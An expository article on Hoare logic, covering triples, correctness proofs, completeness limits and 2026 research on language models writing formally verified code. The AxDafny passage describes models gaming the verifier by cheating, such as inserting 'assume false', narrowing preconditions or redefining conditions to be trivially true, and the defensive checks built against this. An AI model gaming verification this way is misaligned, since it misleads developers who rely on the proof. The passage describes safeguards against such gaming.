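# Hoare logic triples and their limits for specifying the safety of AI-generated and self-modified code

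## What a Hoare triple says

Hoare logic is a formal system for proving that a computer program does what it should. Its basic unit is the Hoare triple, usually written {P} C {Q}, which states that if the *precondition* P holds before the code C runs, the *postcondition* Q holds after C finishes. Most tools that prove programs correct are based on statements of this form, and programmers now use some of these tools on code written by language models. The value of such a proof depends on what a triple means and what it leaves out.

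Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea behind Hoare triples to three articles, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart. For each box, he asked for a proof that if control enters along an arrow whose proposition is true, it leaves (if it leaves at all) along another arrow whose proposition is true. It follows by induction on the number of steps that if the initial values satisfy one relation, the final values satisfy another. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave Floyd full credit for this treatment, applied it to program texts instead of flowcharts, and gave it a notation. He put the braces around the program, as in P {C} Q, and later authors moved them to the conditions.

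Leslie Lamport, who extended Floyd's method to concurrent programs, regards Floyd's and Hoare's methods as mathematically equivalent. Lamport (2024) says in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that Hoare's became the standard because a proof has the same structure as the program, so a proof about a long statement breaks up into separate proofs about its parts.

### States, assertions and runs

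A *program state* is the values of all variables and memory cells at one moment, as represented in the chosen model of the machine. For a program with two integer variables, "x = 5 and y = 2" describes one state completely. An *assertion* is a condition that is true or false of a state, such as x ≥ y. It can also be treated as the set of states for which it is true. P and Q are assertions, so they can describe only what the model includes. If the model has no clock, no assertion can be about elapsed time.

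The triple {P} C {Q} is true when every run of C that starts in a state satisfying P and reaches a final state ends in a state satisfying Q. The lecture notes *Axiomatic Semantics and Hoare Logic* use this meaning as the test any set of proof rules must pass. If the rules yield {P} C {Q}, P is true of state v, and C can go from v to final state v′, then Q must be true of v′.

A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} applies to every run of the program C that starts in a state satisfying P. The triple {x ≥ 5} x := x + 5 {x ≥ 10} therefore covers infinitely many starting states, whereas a test covers one. A single bad run is enough to refute a triple. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x − 1 {x ≥ 0} is false because a run that starts with x = 0 ends with x = −1. If a program can behave in several ways from the same starting state, all of them have to end in a state satisfying Q. The states in between don't matter,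 so code that sets x to −1 and then to 5 satisfies the postcondition x ≥ 0.

### Partial and total correctness

Hoare's example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction and leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All variables are non-negative integers.

```
{true}
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
{r < y  and  x = r + y × q}
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, the loop reduces r from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, and stops with q = 3, so 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. With y = 0, the loop subtracts zero forever. The triple is still true because it only restricts the final states of runs that terminate. Hoare acknowledged that his postcondition expressed a necessary but not a sufficient condition for correctness, and wrote that readers should read the notation as assuming that the program successfully terminates.

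This reading is called *partial correctness*, meaning that the result is right if the code finishes. *Total correctness*, which many authors write as [P] C [Q], adds that the code finishes from every state satisfying P. The division program with precondition "true" is partially but not totally correct. It becomes totally correct if the precondition is strengthened to y > 0, because each pass through the loop lowers r by at least one and r cannot fall below zero. Floyd's separate method for proving termination uses this kind of quantity, which every step decreases and which cannot decrease indefinitely.

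Besides infinite loops, Hoare considered programs that stop before finishing because a number exceeds its range or because storage or time runs out. He thought it better, on the whole, to prove conditional correctness and rely on the machine to warn when it hits such a limit, since a proof that it never does would depend on the size and speed of a particular computer.

### Logical and ghost variables

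The division triple has another gap, which shows up when one treats it as a specification, that is, as conditions for somebody else's code to meet. Consider this program:

```
x := 0;  y := 1;  r := 0;  q := 0
```

A program that sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 satisfies the same precondition and postcondition as Hoare's division program. In the final state, r is less than y and x = r + y × q, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0. But the program has overwritten its inputs instead of dividing them. Hoare's program leaves x and y unchanged, so the gap was harmless in his example, but the two conditions don't require other programs to do the same. A postcondition applies only to the final state, and the initial values may have been overwritten by then.

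*Logical variables* close the gap. A logical variable is a name that occurs only in P and Q, never in the code, so the code has no way to change it. The standard small example is

{x = n} x := x + 1 {x = n + 1}

which one reads as holding for every value of n: whatever x was, it is now one more. Without n there is no way to write this down. The attempt {true} x := x + 1 {x = x + 1} compares the final x with itself and is false. For division, the repaired specification has the precondition "x = a and y = b" and the postcondition "r < b and a = r + b × q", and the cheating program fails it (take a = 17 and b = 5).

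A *ghost variable* is a variable that someone writing a proof adds to the program to record something the program itself does not store. It changes as the program runs, whereas a logical variable keeps one value throughout. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) contains an early example. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another process takes them out. The program keeps two counters that wrap round to zero at a fixed number. To prove that the buffer never overflows and that no process takes a message from an empty buffer, Lamport added two "fictitious variables". One counts all the messages sent and the other counts all the messages received, without wrapping round, and he proved that their difference always stays between 0 and b. The code must never use a ghost variable to decide what to do next, so deleting all ghost variables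 after the proof leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

### The triple as a contract

In everyday use triples look less like logic. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a tool that checks mechanically that code meets its specification. A Dafny programmer writes the precondition after the word `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`. Here is a method modelled on one in the official Dafny guide:

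```
method Bracket(x: int, d: int) returns (low: int, high: int)
  requires d > 0
  ensures low < x < high
{
  low := x - d;
  high := x + d;
}
```

As a triple, the method is {d > 0} low := x − d; high := x + d {low < x < high}. If the programmer deletes the `requires` line, Dafny rejects the method because d could then be zero or negative. The specification needs no logical variable because Dafny makes input parameters read-only, so x in the postcondition still has the value the caller supplied. Dafny marks ghost variables with the keyword `ghost`.

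Programmers call the precondition and postcondition together a *contract* because they divide the work between the method's caller and its author. The caller must make the precondition true, the author must then make the postcondition true, and each may rely on the other having done so. Dafny checks both obligations one method at a time, and when it checks a call, it uses only the called method's contract and ignores its body. The guide illustrates this with a method Abs, meant to compute absolute values, whose contract only requires the result to be at least zero. Dafny cannot prove from this contract that Abs(3) is 3, because a body that always returns 0 would also satisfy it.

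In addition to the partial-correctness triple, Dafny proves that the code terminates, except in loops the programmer has exempted, and that it has no run-time errors such as division by zero or an out-of-bounds array index. Dafny's quick reference lists two further clauses that help with these proofs. The `decreases` clause gives a quantity whose decrease shows that the code terminates, and the `modifies` clause lists the objects whose contents the method may change.

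### Two extreme cases

Extreme values of P and Q are a good test of whether one has understood the definition.

If P is "false", a condition that no state satisfies, then {false} C {Q} is true for every C and every Q, because the definition covers only runs that start in a state satisfying P, and there are none. A contradictory precondition may not be obvious. For example, one that requires x > 10 on one line and x < 5 on another is equivalent to "false", so a verifier will accept any method body with it. Verified callers are safe from such a method because they can never prove its precondition and so can never call it. An unverified caller can still call it, and the proof guarantees nothing about what happens then.

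Now let Q be "true", which every state satisfies. Then {P} C {true} holds for every P and C, so it excludes no result. Dafny treats a missing `ensures` clause as this postcondition, so a method without one can pass verification while returning nonsense. Verification then shows only that the method terminates without run-time errors. (Under total correctness, however, [P] C [true] does require that C finish from every state satisfying P. {true} C {false} holds exactly when C never finishes.) Abs lies between the extremes. Its single postcondition excludes negative results but allows every other wrong answer, and this gap is harder to notice than a postcondition that excludes nothing.

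### Who wrote the code, and whether it stays the same

Hoare's article opens with the claim that all the properties of a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text alone. The definition of a triple accordingly refers to states and runs, not to the program's author. A proof about a sorting routine holds whether a student, a compiler or a language model produced the routine, even if the author meant to deceive. A hostile author cannot make the code violate a true triple but can exploit whatever P and Q leave open, and it still matters who wrote those conditions. Hoare also noted that one may always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness, so generated code can replace handwritten code without a new proof of everything around it.

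All this assumes that C is a fixed text. Much of the code that language models write meets this assumption, so for the purposes of proof it is ordinary code. A model produces a function, a developer or an automated pipeline saves it, and the text stays the same until somebody edits it.

*Self-modifying code* loads, generates or changes instructions while it runs. Examples include a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code for a program while running it, and an agent program that gets a script from a language model and executes it. Nobody can write out the complete C beforehand, because part of it will exist only later, as data in memory or as input from outside.

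A *self-rewriting program* produces a new version of its own source, which then replaces it, as when a coding agent edits its own source files and restarts. Each version may stay fixed while it runs, in which case one can prove triples about it in the usual way. But a triple about version 1 covers only runs of version 1, and it has no bearing on version 2 unless its postcondition constrains the new source text that version 1 outputs. A single system can both generate instructions as it runs and replace its own source.

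### Two meanings of "safety"

In this field, a *safety property* states that something will not happen. Lamport introduced this meaning of "safety" in 1977, and his example was partial correctness, meaning that a program that starts with the right input cannot stop with the wrong output. A *liveness property* states that something must happen, for instance that the program terminates. Neither term had anything to do with injury or damage. Lamport took both names from Petri nets, a mathematical model of concurrent systems.

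Engineers who work on dangerous machinery use "safety" in a different sense. Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, defines it as freedom from accidents, and an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, such as death, injury, property damage or pollution. The debate about AI mostly follows this usage. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds the idea of preventing or reducing harm from AI systems nearly everywhere in researchers' descriptions of their field. The two senses mix where the communities meet, as in the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which acknowledges that safety has no single concise definition. Its examples range from a quadrotor not hitting the ceiling, which one can express as a set of permitted states, to "avoiding harm" in general.

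Whether something is a safety property in the formal sense does not depend on whether it prevents harm. "The routine never returns an unsorted list" is a safety property, though an unsorted list will seldom hurt anyone. "After the operator presses the button, the saw eventually stops" is a liveness property, though it may prevent an injury. Meeting a specification also does not prevent harm if the specification is wrong. A medical pump that delivers exactly the dose in its contract satisfies its triple even if that dose is lethal. Briand (2010), in *INF4290 Safety*, lists this among the ways a reliable system can be unsafe, since the system can behave as specified and still cause an accident. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) attributes some harms to the intent behind the specification and criticizes AI developers who treat a system as safe because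 it does what they intended.

A triple counts as evidence about harm only if someone has restated the harm as a condition on program states. "Altitude below ceiling height" does this for the quadrotor, as long as the altitude stored in the program matches the quadrotor's actual altitude.

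## How a triple is proved

A proof in Hoare logic works from the program text, using one rule for each kind of statement and one further rule that adjusts the conditions. Test runs usually cannot prove a triple, however many there are, because it usually covers infinitely many starting states.

### The rules

In this table, Q[x := e] stands for Q with the expression e in place of every x.

| Rule | Conclusion | What one has to prove first | Why it is sound |
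|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | {Q[x := e]} x := e {Q} | nothing | Afterwards x has the value that e had before, so Q is true of x if it was true of e. |
| Sequence | {P} C1; C2 {Q} | {P} C1 {R} and {R} C2 {Q}, for some R | C2 starts in the state in which C1 ends. |
| Conditional | {P} if B then C1 else C2 {Q} | {P and B} C1 {Q} and {P and not B} C2 {Q} | Only one branch runs, and the test has settled whether B is true. |
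| Loop | {I} while B do C {I and not B} | {I and B} C {I} | Every pass preserves I, and the loop stops only when B is false. |
| Consequence | {P} C {Q} | P implies P′, {P′} C {Q′}, and Q′ implies Q | A state that satisfies P also satisfies P′, and a final state that satisfies Q′ also satisfies Q. |

Hoare's 1969 article has all of these except the conditional rule, a version of which appeared two years later.

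The assignment rule works backwards from the postcondition. To find what must hold before x := x + 5 so that x ≥ 10 holds after it, one replaces x by x + 5 in the postcondition, which gives x + 5 ≥ 10, or x ≥ 5. A forward rule that simply added "x = e" to whatever held before would fail when e contains x, because it would yield {true} x := x + 1 {x = x + 1}. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, extract a correct forward rule from Floyd's article, but it needs an extra name for the old value of x. They also note that the backward rule first appeared in James King's doctoral thesis of 1969.

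Only the consequence rule has premises that aren't about programs. "P implies P′" is ordinary mathematics, and the rules for statements can't be used to prove it. This matters for how many true triples the rules can prove.

### The division program

Hoare's proof of his division program, which subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q for as long as y ≤ r, takes twelve lines. Most of them are routine once one has the right *loop invariant*, a condition that holds before the loop and after each pass through it. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. On x = 17 and y = 5 it works out as follows:

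| Passes completed | r | q | r + 5 × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 + 0 = 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 15 = 17 |

The table only illustrates one run. The proof covers all of them, and it has three parts.

First, the invariant x = r + y × q must hold when the loop begins. Working backwards through q := 0 and then r := x turns it into x = r + y × 0 and then x = x + y × 0. This is true for all x and y, so the precondition "true" is enough.

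Each pass through the loop must also preserve the invariant. Working backwards through q := q + 1 and r := r − y turns the invariant into x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1). This simplifies to the original invariant if y ≤ r. The condition is needed because Hoare's variables are non-negative integers, so subtracting y from r and adding it back gives r again only if y is no larger than r. The loop test ensures that y ≤ r when the body runs, so the body preserves the invariant.

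When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and y ≤ r is false. So x = r + y × q and r < y, which is the postcondition.

*Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs* (Frade and Pinto, 2008) points out that the rule only requires the body to re-establish the invariant by the end of each pass, so the invariant can be false in the middle of one. After the first subtraction, for example, r is 12 and q is still 0, so r + 5 × q is 12, not 17.

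Finding an invariant is harder than checking one. The condition r ≤ x holds at every pass and every pass preserves it, but it is too weak to yield the postcondition. A proposed invariant can also be true at every pass of every run and still need strengthening before it can be proved. The condition q ≤ x is an example when y is at least 1. The loop rule requires a pass to preserve the condition from every state that satisfies both it and the loop test, including states that no run reaches. One such state is x = 5, y = 5, q = 5 and r = 7, from which another pass makes q equal to 6. Adding x = r + y × q to the condition excludes this state and allows the proof to succeed.

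### Proving that the loop ends

Every step of this proof is also valid for y = 0, when the loop never ends. With x = 17, the invariant 17 = 17 + 0 × q holds at each pass. The postcondition would require r < 0, which is impossible because r is a non-negative integer. So for y = 0, Hoare's partial-correctness proof amounts to a proof of {y = 0} C {false}, which means that the program never stops.

For total correctness, the loop rule needs Floyd's decreasing quantity, here called a *measure* (other names are variant and termination function). It is an integer expression t. The invariant must imply t ≥ 0, and every pass must lower t. In the form that Apt and Olderog give, the second requirement is itself a triple, with a logical variable z that holds the old value:

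{I and B and t = z} C {t < z}

For division the measure is r, and the invariant becomes "r ≥ 0 and y > 0 and x = r + y × q". Let z be the value of r at the start of a pass. Working backwards from r < z through the body gives r − y < z, which simplifies to y > 0 because r = z at the start. If y = 0, the requirement becomes z < z, so the proof fails in exactly the case where the program loops forever.

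The measure need not fall by any particular amount. A rule Harel published in 1979 requires a counter that drops by exactly one at each pass, so proving that division terminates would require working out how many subtractions remain. Apt and Olderog consider this a disadvantage, because a termination proof doesn't need such precise information. Informal termination arguments can contain mistakes that a formal rule would expose. Hoare gave an informal argument in 1971 for FIND, a program that finds the element of a given rank in an array. When Filliâtre carried out the proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2007, he noticed that some of the invariants in Hoare's termination argument were not actually invariants.

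### How a verifier uses the rules

Somebody who applies the rules by hand has to choose the condition R between two statements, decide when to use the consequence rule, and find the invariants. Edsger Dijkstra showed in 1975 how to calculate most of this. The *weakest precondition* wp(C, Q) is the condition satisfied by exactly those states from which C is certain to finish in a state satisfying Q. To prove [P] C [Q] it is then enough to prove that P implies wp(C, Q). For code without loops, the calculation follows the program text:

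```
wp(x := e, Q)               =  Q[x := e]
wp(C1; C2, Q)               =  wp(C1, wp(C2, Q))
wp(if B then C1 else C2, Q) =  (B implies wp(C1, Q))
                               and (not B implies wp(C2, Q))
```

The Dafny method Bracket, which computes low := x − d and high := x + d, has the postcondition low < x < high. Replacing high by x + d and then low by x − d gives x − d < x < x + d, which simplifies to d > 0, the method's `requires` clause.

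Partial correctness uses the *weakest liberal precondition*, or wlp, which also includes the states from which C never finishes. The same three equations hold for wlp.

Loops are the obstacle because Dijkstra's weakest precondition for a loop amounts to "the loop finishes in Q after no passes, or after at most one, or after at most two", and so on without end. In the Cambridge lecture *Hoare logic* (2017), Pichon-Pharabod says that no general finite formula exists for this condition, since otherwise invariants would be easy to find. Apt and Olderog qualify this by noting that the condition can be encoded as a finite formula in the language of integer arithmetic, but the result is so unnatural that it is of little use in finding invariants. In practice, the programmer therefore supplies the invariant and the tool calculates the rest.

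The tool then produces *verification conditions*, formulas that contain no program statements and that together imply the triple. For the division program, with one extra annotation before the loop, Pichon-Pharabod lists four:

1. true implies (x = x and 0 = 0)
2. (r = x and q = 0) implies x = r + y × q
3. (x = r + y × q and y ≤ r) implies x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1)
4. (x = r + y × q and not y ≤ r) implies (x = r + y × q and r < y)

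The first two cover the code before the loop, the third covers a pass through it, and the fourth covers its end. An automatic prover can settle all four. As Apt and Olderog describe, Dafny's verifier translates the program into the input language of a second tool, Boogie. Boogie generates the verification conditions and passes them to an *SMT* (satisfiability modulo theories) *solver*, by default Z3. An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, with built-in support for things like integers and arrays. It proves a verification condition by looking for values that make the condition false and showing that there are none.

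Suppose the programmer had supplied the weak invariant r ≤ x. The fourth condition would then be "(r ≤ x and r < y) implies (x = r + y × q and r < y)", which is false for x = 17, y = 5, r = 2, q = 0. The program is correct and never ends in that state, but the tool has no information about the loop beyond its invariant, so it would report that the postcondition might not hold. A rejected program may therefore have a bug, a weak invariant, or a verification condition that is true but too hard for the solver. Researchers trying to verify TimSort, a sorting routine in the Java standard library, found a bug in it. They then specified a corrected version and proved that it meets this specification and terminates.

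*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes the usual division of labour in tools such as Dafny and Verus, where solvers handle the routine logic and developers supply the parts that need insight, a job that language models now share. Other techniques don't need hand-written invariants but are limited in other ways. Traditional model checking covers only programs with finitely many states, bounded model checking covers only runs up to a fixed length, and abstract interpretation computes invariants automatically but only approximates the strongest ones.

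### What a call leaves unchanged

A verifier handles a procedure call using only the called procedure's contract, and this works even when a procedure calls itself. Apt and Olderog describe a rule Hoare introduced for this case in 1971, which lets one assume the procedure's triple while proving that its body satisfies it. This isn't circular under partial correctness, because a call that returns contains only finitely many nested calls. One can prove the triple for the innermost call, which makes no further calls, and then work outwards.

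To reason about a procedure call, one needs to know which variables the procedure leaves unchanged, and its contract may not specify them. Suppose y = 5 before a call to a procedure with the contract {true} … {x = 0}. The contract does not guarantee that y = 5 afterwards, since a procedure that sets both variables to 0 also satisfies it. For simple variables, one can tell from the program text which ones stay unchanged, and the *rule of invariance* uses this information. From {P} C {Q} one may conclude {P and R} C {Q and R}, as long as C assigns to no variable that occurs in R.

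A naive use of the assignment rule can fail for arrays and pointers, because two expressions may refer to the same memory cell. If a[1] and a[2] are both 2, the assignment a[a[2]] := 1 sets a[2] to 1. Afterwards a[a[2]] means a[1], which is still 2, but the naive rule "proves" that it is 1. De Bakker repaired the rule for arrays in 1980 by having the substitution check whether two indices are equal. Programs with many pointers need many such checks. Stating that ten pointers all refer to different cells takes 45 inequalities, and every contract that touches the structure would have to include them.

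*Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the information into the conditions. A state now has two parts, the values of the variables and a *heap* that maps addresses to contents. The condition x ↦ 21 means that the heap consists of a single cell, at address x, which contains 21. The new connective ∗ reads "and separately". P ∗ Q means that one can split the heap into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q. The rule for writing to memory mentions only the cell it changes (a dash stands for any contents):

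{x ↦ −} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7}

The *frame rule* extends such a local triple to a larger memory. From {P} C {Q} it concludes {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, again provided that C assigns to no variable in R. With y ↦ 21 as R, we get

{x ↦ 21 ∗ y ↦ 21} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7 ∗ y ↦ 21}

The corresponding claim with an ordinary "and" would be false, because "cell x contains 21 and cell y contains 21" is also true when x and y are the same address, and then the write changes both. The ∗ excludes that case without a separate condition that x ≠ y.

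The frame rule is sound because triples have a stricter meaning in separation logic. When the code starts in a state that satisfies P, it must not touch any cells except those that P describes and those that it allocates itself, so it cannot touch cells that belong to R. The precondition therefore has to cover every cell the code uses, including those it only reads, but a proof about a procedure that changes one list stays valid in a program with a thousand other data structures. Similarly, if two parallel threads operate on separate parts of the heap, one can verify each alone and join their conditions with ∗. Dafny's `modifies` clause also addresses the problem of showing what code leaves unchanged. In the basic form of separation logic, the heap holds data and addresses but no instructions, so code held in memory needs further rules.

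### Which true triples have a proof

A proof system is *sound* if every triple it proves is true, and *complete* if it proves every true triple. The rules in the table are sound as long as every implication used with the consequence rule is true. Adding rules for richer languages can easily make a system unsound. Apt and Olderog mention a procedure-call rule for the programming language Euclid that turned out to be unsound. In 1981, Apt stated without proof that a system for the total correctness of recursive procedures was sound, but other work showed in 1990 that it wasn't. It could be used to prove that a procedure terminates even though its body only calls itself twice. Researchers have since checked the soundness of several such systems with proof assistants.

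The rules in the table are incomplete because they contain no arithmetic. For example, the triple {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1} is true, but proving it requires the fact that 0 ≠ 1. Adding axioms for arithmetic helps with this example but cannot make the rules complete, because no list of axioms that a machine can check yields all the truths of arithmetic.

The halting problem also shows that no sound system with machine-checkable proofs can prove every true triple. The triple {true} C {false} means that C never halts. If a system could prove every true triple, one could run any program C on a fixed input while searching through all possible proofs for one of {true} C {false}. Either the program would stop or the search would find a proof. This would decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Proving a single triple can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. Suppose C checks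 the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. A proof of {true} C {false} would then prove Goldbach's conjecture.

Stephen Cook separated the two sources of difficulty in 1978 by asking what the rules could prove if every true statement about the data could be used as an assumption. Completeness in this sense is called *relative completeness*. A proof may still need an intermediate condition that the assertion language cannot express, and in the same year Wand published an example of a true triple that cannot be proved for this reason. Cook therefore required the language to be *expressive*, meaning that for every precondition and program it has a formula for the set of states the program can end in when started from that precondition. Under these assumptions, Hoare's rules prove every true partial-correctness triple about programs built from assignments,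 sequences, conditionals and while loops.

The hard part of Cook's theorem is showing that a suitable invariant always exists. Edmund Clarke later found a short argument that defines expressiveness using weakest liberal preconditions. Let I be the condition "if the loop starts here and finishes, Q holds at the end", which is the loop's weakest liberal precondition. If I and B are true and the body runs once, the same loop remains with the same goal, so I still holds. If I is true and B is false, the loop ends immediately, so Q already holds. And if the triple is true, P implies I. A correct loop therefore always has an invariant, at least in programs on integers, where arithmetic can express it. The argument doesn't show how to write that invariant in a form that a solver can handle.

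Clarke also showed in 1979 that for some programming languages even relative completeness is out of reach. His language combines five features that ALGOL 60 and Pascal have:

- procedures that take other procedures as parameters
- recursion
- static scope, where a name refers to the variable visible at the point where the procedure was declared
- global variables in procedure bodies
- procedures declared inside other procedures

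The proof uses programs whose variables can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1. One can then check any assertion by trying all the values, without Cook's oracle. If a sound and relatively complete system existed, the search through all proofs described above would decide whether such programs halt. This is decidable for simple while programs, because a program with finitely many states either stops or repeats a state. But a program with all five features has unlimited storage in its chain of unfinished procedure calls. Clarke used this chain to simulate a machine that works on a queue of unlimited length. Each unfinished call holds one entry of the queue, and a procedure passed as a parameter gives access to the earlier entries. Whether such machines halt is undecidable, so the proof system cannot exist.

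Clarke claimed that a sound and relatively complete system would be possible if a language dropped any one of the five features and also forbade procedures from taking themselves as parameters. He proved this only for the removal of static scope, and in 1980 Langmaack and Olderog found a mistake in his argument for removing global variables. German, Clarke and Halpern supplied a system for that case in 1989, ten years after Clarke's claim, in a paper of more than 90 pages. Clarke's theorem rules out a set of Hoare-style rules that would prove every true triple in a language with all five features, such as Python or JavaScript. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program in such a language.

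All of these limits concern true triples that a given system or solver fails to prove. In such cases one can usually try a stronger invariant, another axiom, a richer assertion language or a simpler program. But even a better solver can't help with a property that no triple can state. For example, "every user who asks for the printer eventually gets it" may be true of a program that shares a printer among several users and runs indefinitely. No triple can state this property, because a triple restricts only final states and the program has none.

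## Proved code written by language models

A proof about a program can be hard to find, but checking a finished proof is mechanical. In 1997, George Necula published *proof-carrying code*, a method for running untrusted programs that uses this difference. The recipient of a program sets a safety policy, for example that the program may read and write only certain memory addresses. The producer sends machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The recipient's computer calculates a formula, called a verification condition, from the received code, and a small checker confirms that the proof proves that formula. Early examples were packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs inside its kernel to select network traffic.

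This procedure does not depend on who produced the code. If someone alters the code in transit, the checker rejects it unless the proof still matches the new verification condition, in which case the altered code also obeys the policy.

Developers who use a language model are in the position of someone receiving untrusted code. The model can produce equally fluent explanations for wrong and correct programs, so its explanations are poor evidence that the code is correct. It can also write code faster than anyone can review it. If a proof checker accepts only code proved to meet its contract, the model's mistakes waste only computing time, as long as the contract and the checker are correct.

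In Necula's setting, a single memory policy can serve for every program, but proving that a language model's code gives correct results requires a separate contract for each function. Somebody has to write these contracts, and a proof that code meets its contract does not show that the contract is right.

Tools also differ in what serves as the enclosed proof. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, builds a complete proof, which a small program called the kernel checks. Dafny and Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) work from annotated code, so the recipient has to run the solver again to check a program.

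### The generate-and-verify loop

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a typical system for producing proved code, in which a language model and the Dafny verifier take turns. The loop starts from a contract. Suppose the contract asks for the sum of the numbers from 0 to n, and the model returns this candidate (adapted from an example of theirs):

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
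  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * total == n * (n + 1)
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 2 * total == k * (k + 1)
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The code is correct, but Dafny rejects it. When the loop ends, the verifier can use only the invariant and the fact that k is at least n. The state n = 3, k = 5, total = 15 satisfies both but violates the postcondition, which requires total to be 6. Dafny's error message gives the location of the postcondition it could not prove, and for some failures Dafny can also supply a counterexample. The model gets the message and adds `invariant k <= n`, and Dafny accepts the next attempt.

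AxDafny puts several checks around this exchange, because a model can also make an error message disappear by cheating. Before Dafny runs, a program checks that the new file still contains every `requires` and `ensures` clause from the original. This check would miss an added precondition such as `n < 10`, which would narrow the contract, but the acceptance rules separately forbid any change to the given specification. A text search then checks for constructs that switch off verification. For instance, Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, so everything after `assume false` becomes provable. If Dafny accepts the file, a second language model checks for tricks that the text search misses, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

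After a failure, the model receives its previous attempt, the error messages, and notes summarizing the lessons of all earlier attempts. In the main experiments, it had up to 20 attempts.

A model can also test its invariants before trying to prove them. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) have Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write a second version of each program in Python and run it on random inputs. Their software first checks whether the proposed invariant is true in the states that occur. It then slightly changes some of these states, keeps those that still satisfy the invariant, and checks whether the next pass through the loop breaks it. Such tests could expose an invariant such as q ≤ x in the division program, which is true but too weak to prove on its own.

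### Who writes which part

A proof shows that code meets a contract, so its value depends on where the code and the contract came from. If people have written both, a model can add just the annotations needed for the proof. DafnyBench tests this on 782 verified programs with their invariants and assertions removed. A successful proof applies to the existing code, and the model cannot introduce a bug because it does not change the program.

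If people write only the contract, the accepted code must still meet it on every permitted input, but the model's output determines everything the contract leaves open, including the algorithm.

People can also have the model draft the contract and then review it themselves. Wesselink and his co-authors used this method on 37 complex algorithms from the scientific literature, mostly graph algorithms. Claude turned each published description into pseudocode and a contract and listed the ambiguities it found. After a person approved the pseudocode and contract, software locked the contract and every definition it depends on, since weakening a definition would weaken the contract without changing its text. The model then wrote the invariants and proofs while a person supervised and sometimes suggested a different approach. Many of the verifications took between a few hours and a few days, and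 how far each can be trusted depends on how well its contract was reviewed.

In *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026), the model writes the contract itself, from a task description and some examples. Why3, another solver-based verifier, must then prove that the contract fits the examples. Later repairs may change the code and the annotations but not the contract. For each of 73 tasks, the model wrote four programs, combining arrays or lists with loops or recursion. Of the 292 programs, 96 passed at first and 154 had passed after two rounds of repair. At least one program passed for 49 tasks, five more than with the best single style. Such a proof establishes that the code meets the contract on every permitted input, but not that the contract matches the task beyond the examples. If the model misreads the description in the same way when writing the contract and the code, the proof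 can still succeed.

### Success rates in 2026

Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure how often models succeed. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides equivalent contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 contest problems with Rust solutions and Verus proofs. These three benchmarks consist of short, separate problems, whereas *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) consists of 43 multi-module software projects rewritten in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total.

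| Source and tool | What the model received | Model | Budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Dafny | contract | Gemini 3 Flash | 15 repair rounds | 40.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Verus | contract | Gemini 3 Flash | 15 repair rounds | 24.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Lean | contract | Gemini 3 Flash | 15 repair rounds | 7.8% |
| Breen and colleagues, Dafny | description and contract | AxDafny | 20 attempts | 56.4% |
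| Breen and colleagues, Dafny | description and contract | GPT-5.5 | 1 attempt | 11.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, Verus | contract and code | GPT-5.5 | 1 attempt | 13.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, Verus | description only | GPT-5.5 | 1 attempt | 6.8% |
| Ye and colleagues, Lean | contracts | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 90 minutes | 27 of 43 projects |

One can compare the three AlgoVeri rows with each other, but most other comparisons mix differences in tasks, models and budgets.

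The gap between Dafny and Lean comes partly from the solver, which fills in the logical steps between a Dafny program's annotations. In an interactive tool such as Lean, someone has to build the proof from commands called tactics and auxiliary theorems called lemmas. Zhao's team found that models working in Dafny could usually write valid code and concentrate on the logic. In Lean, they had trouble finding the right steps and sometimes invented tactics or lemmas that don't exist. Verus also uses a solver, but its programs must follow Rust's strict rules about memory, and models often failed to produce code that parsed. The contracts may also have put Lean at a disadvantage, because the team sometimes wrote them in a way that is unusual in Lean to keep their meaning identical across the three languages.

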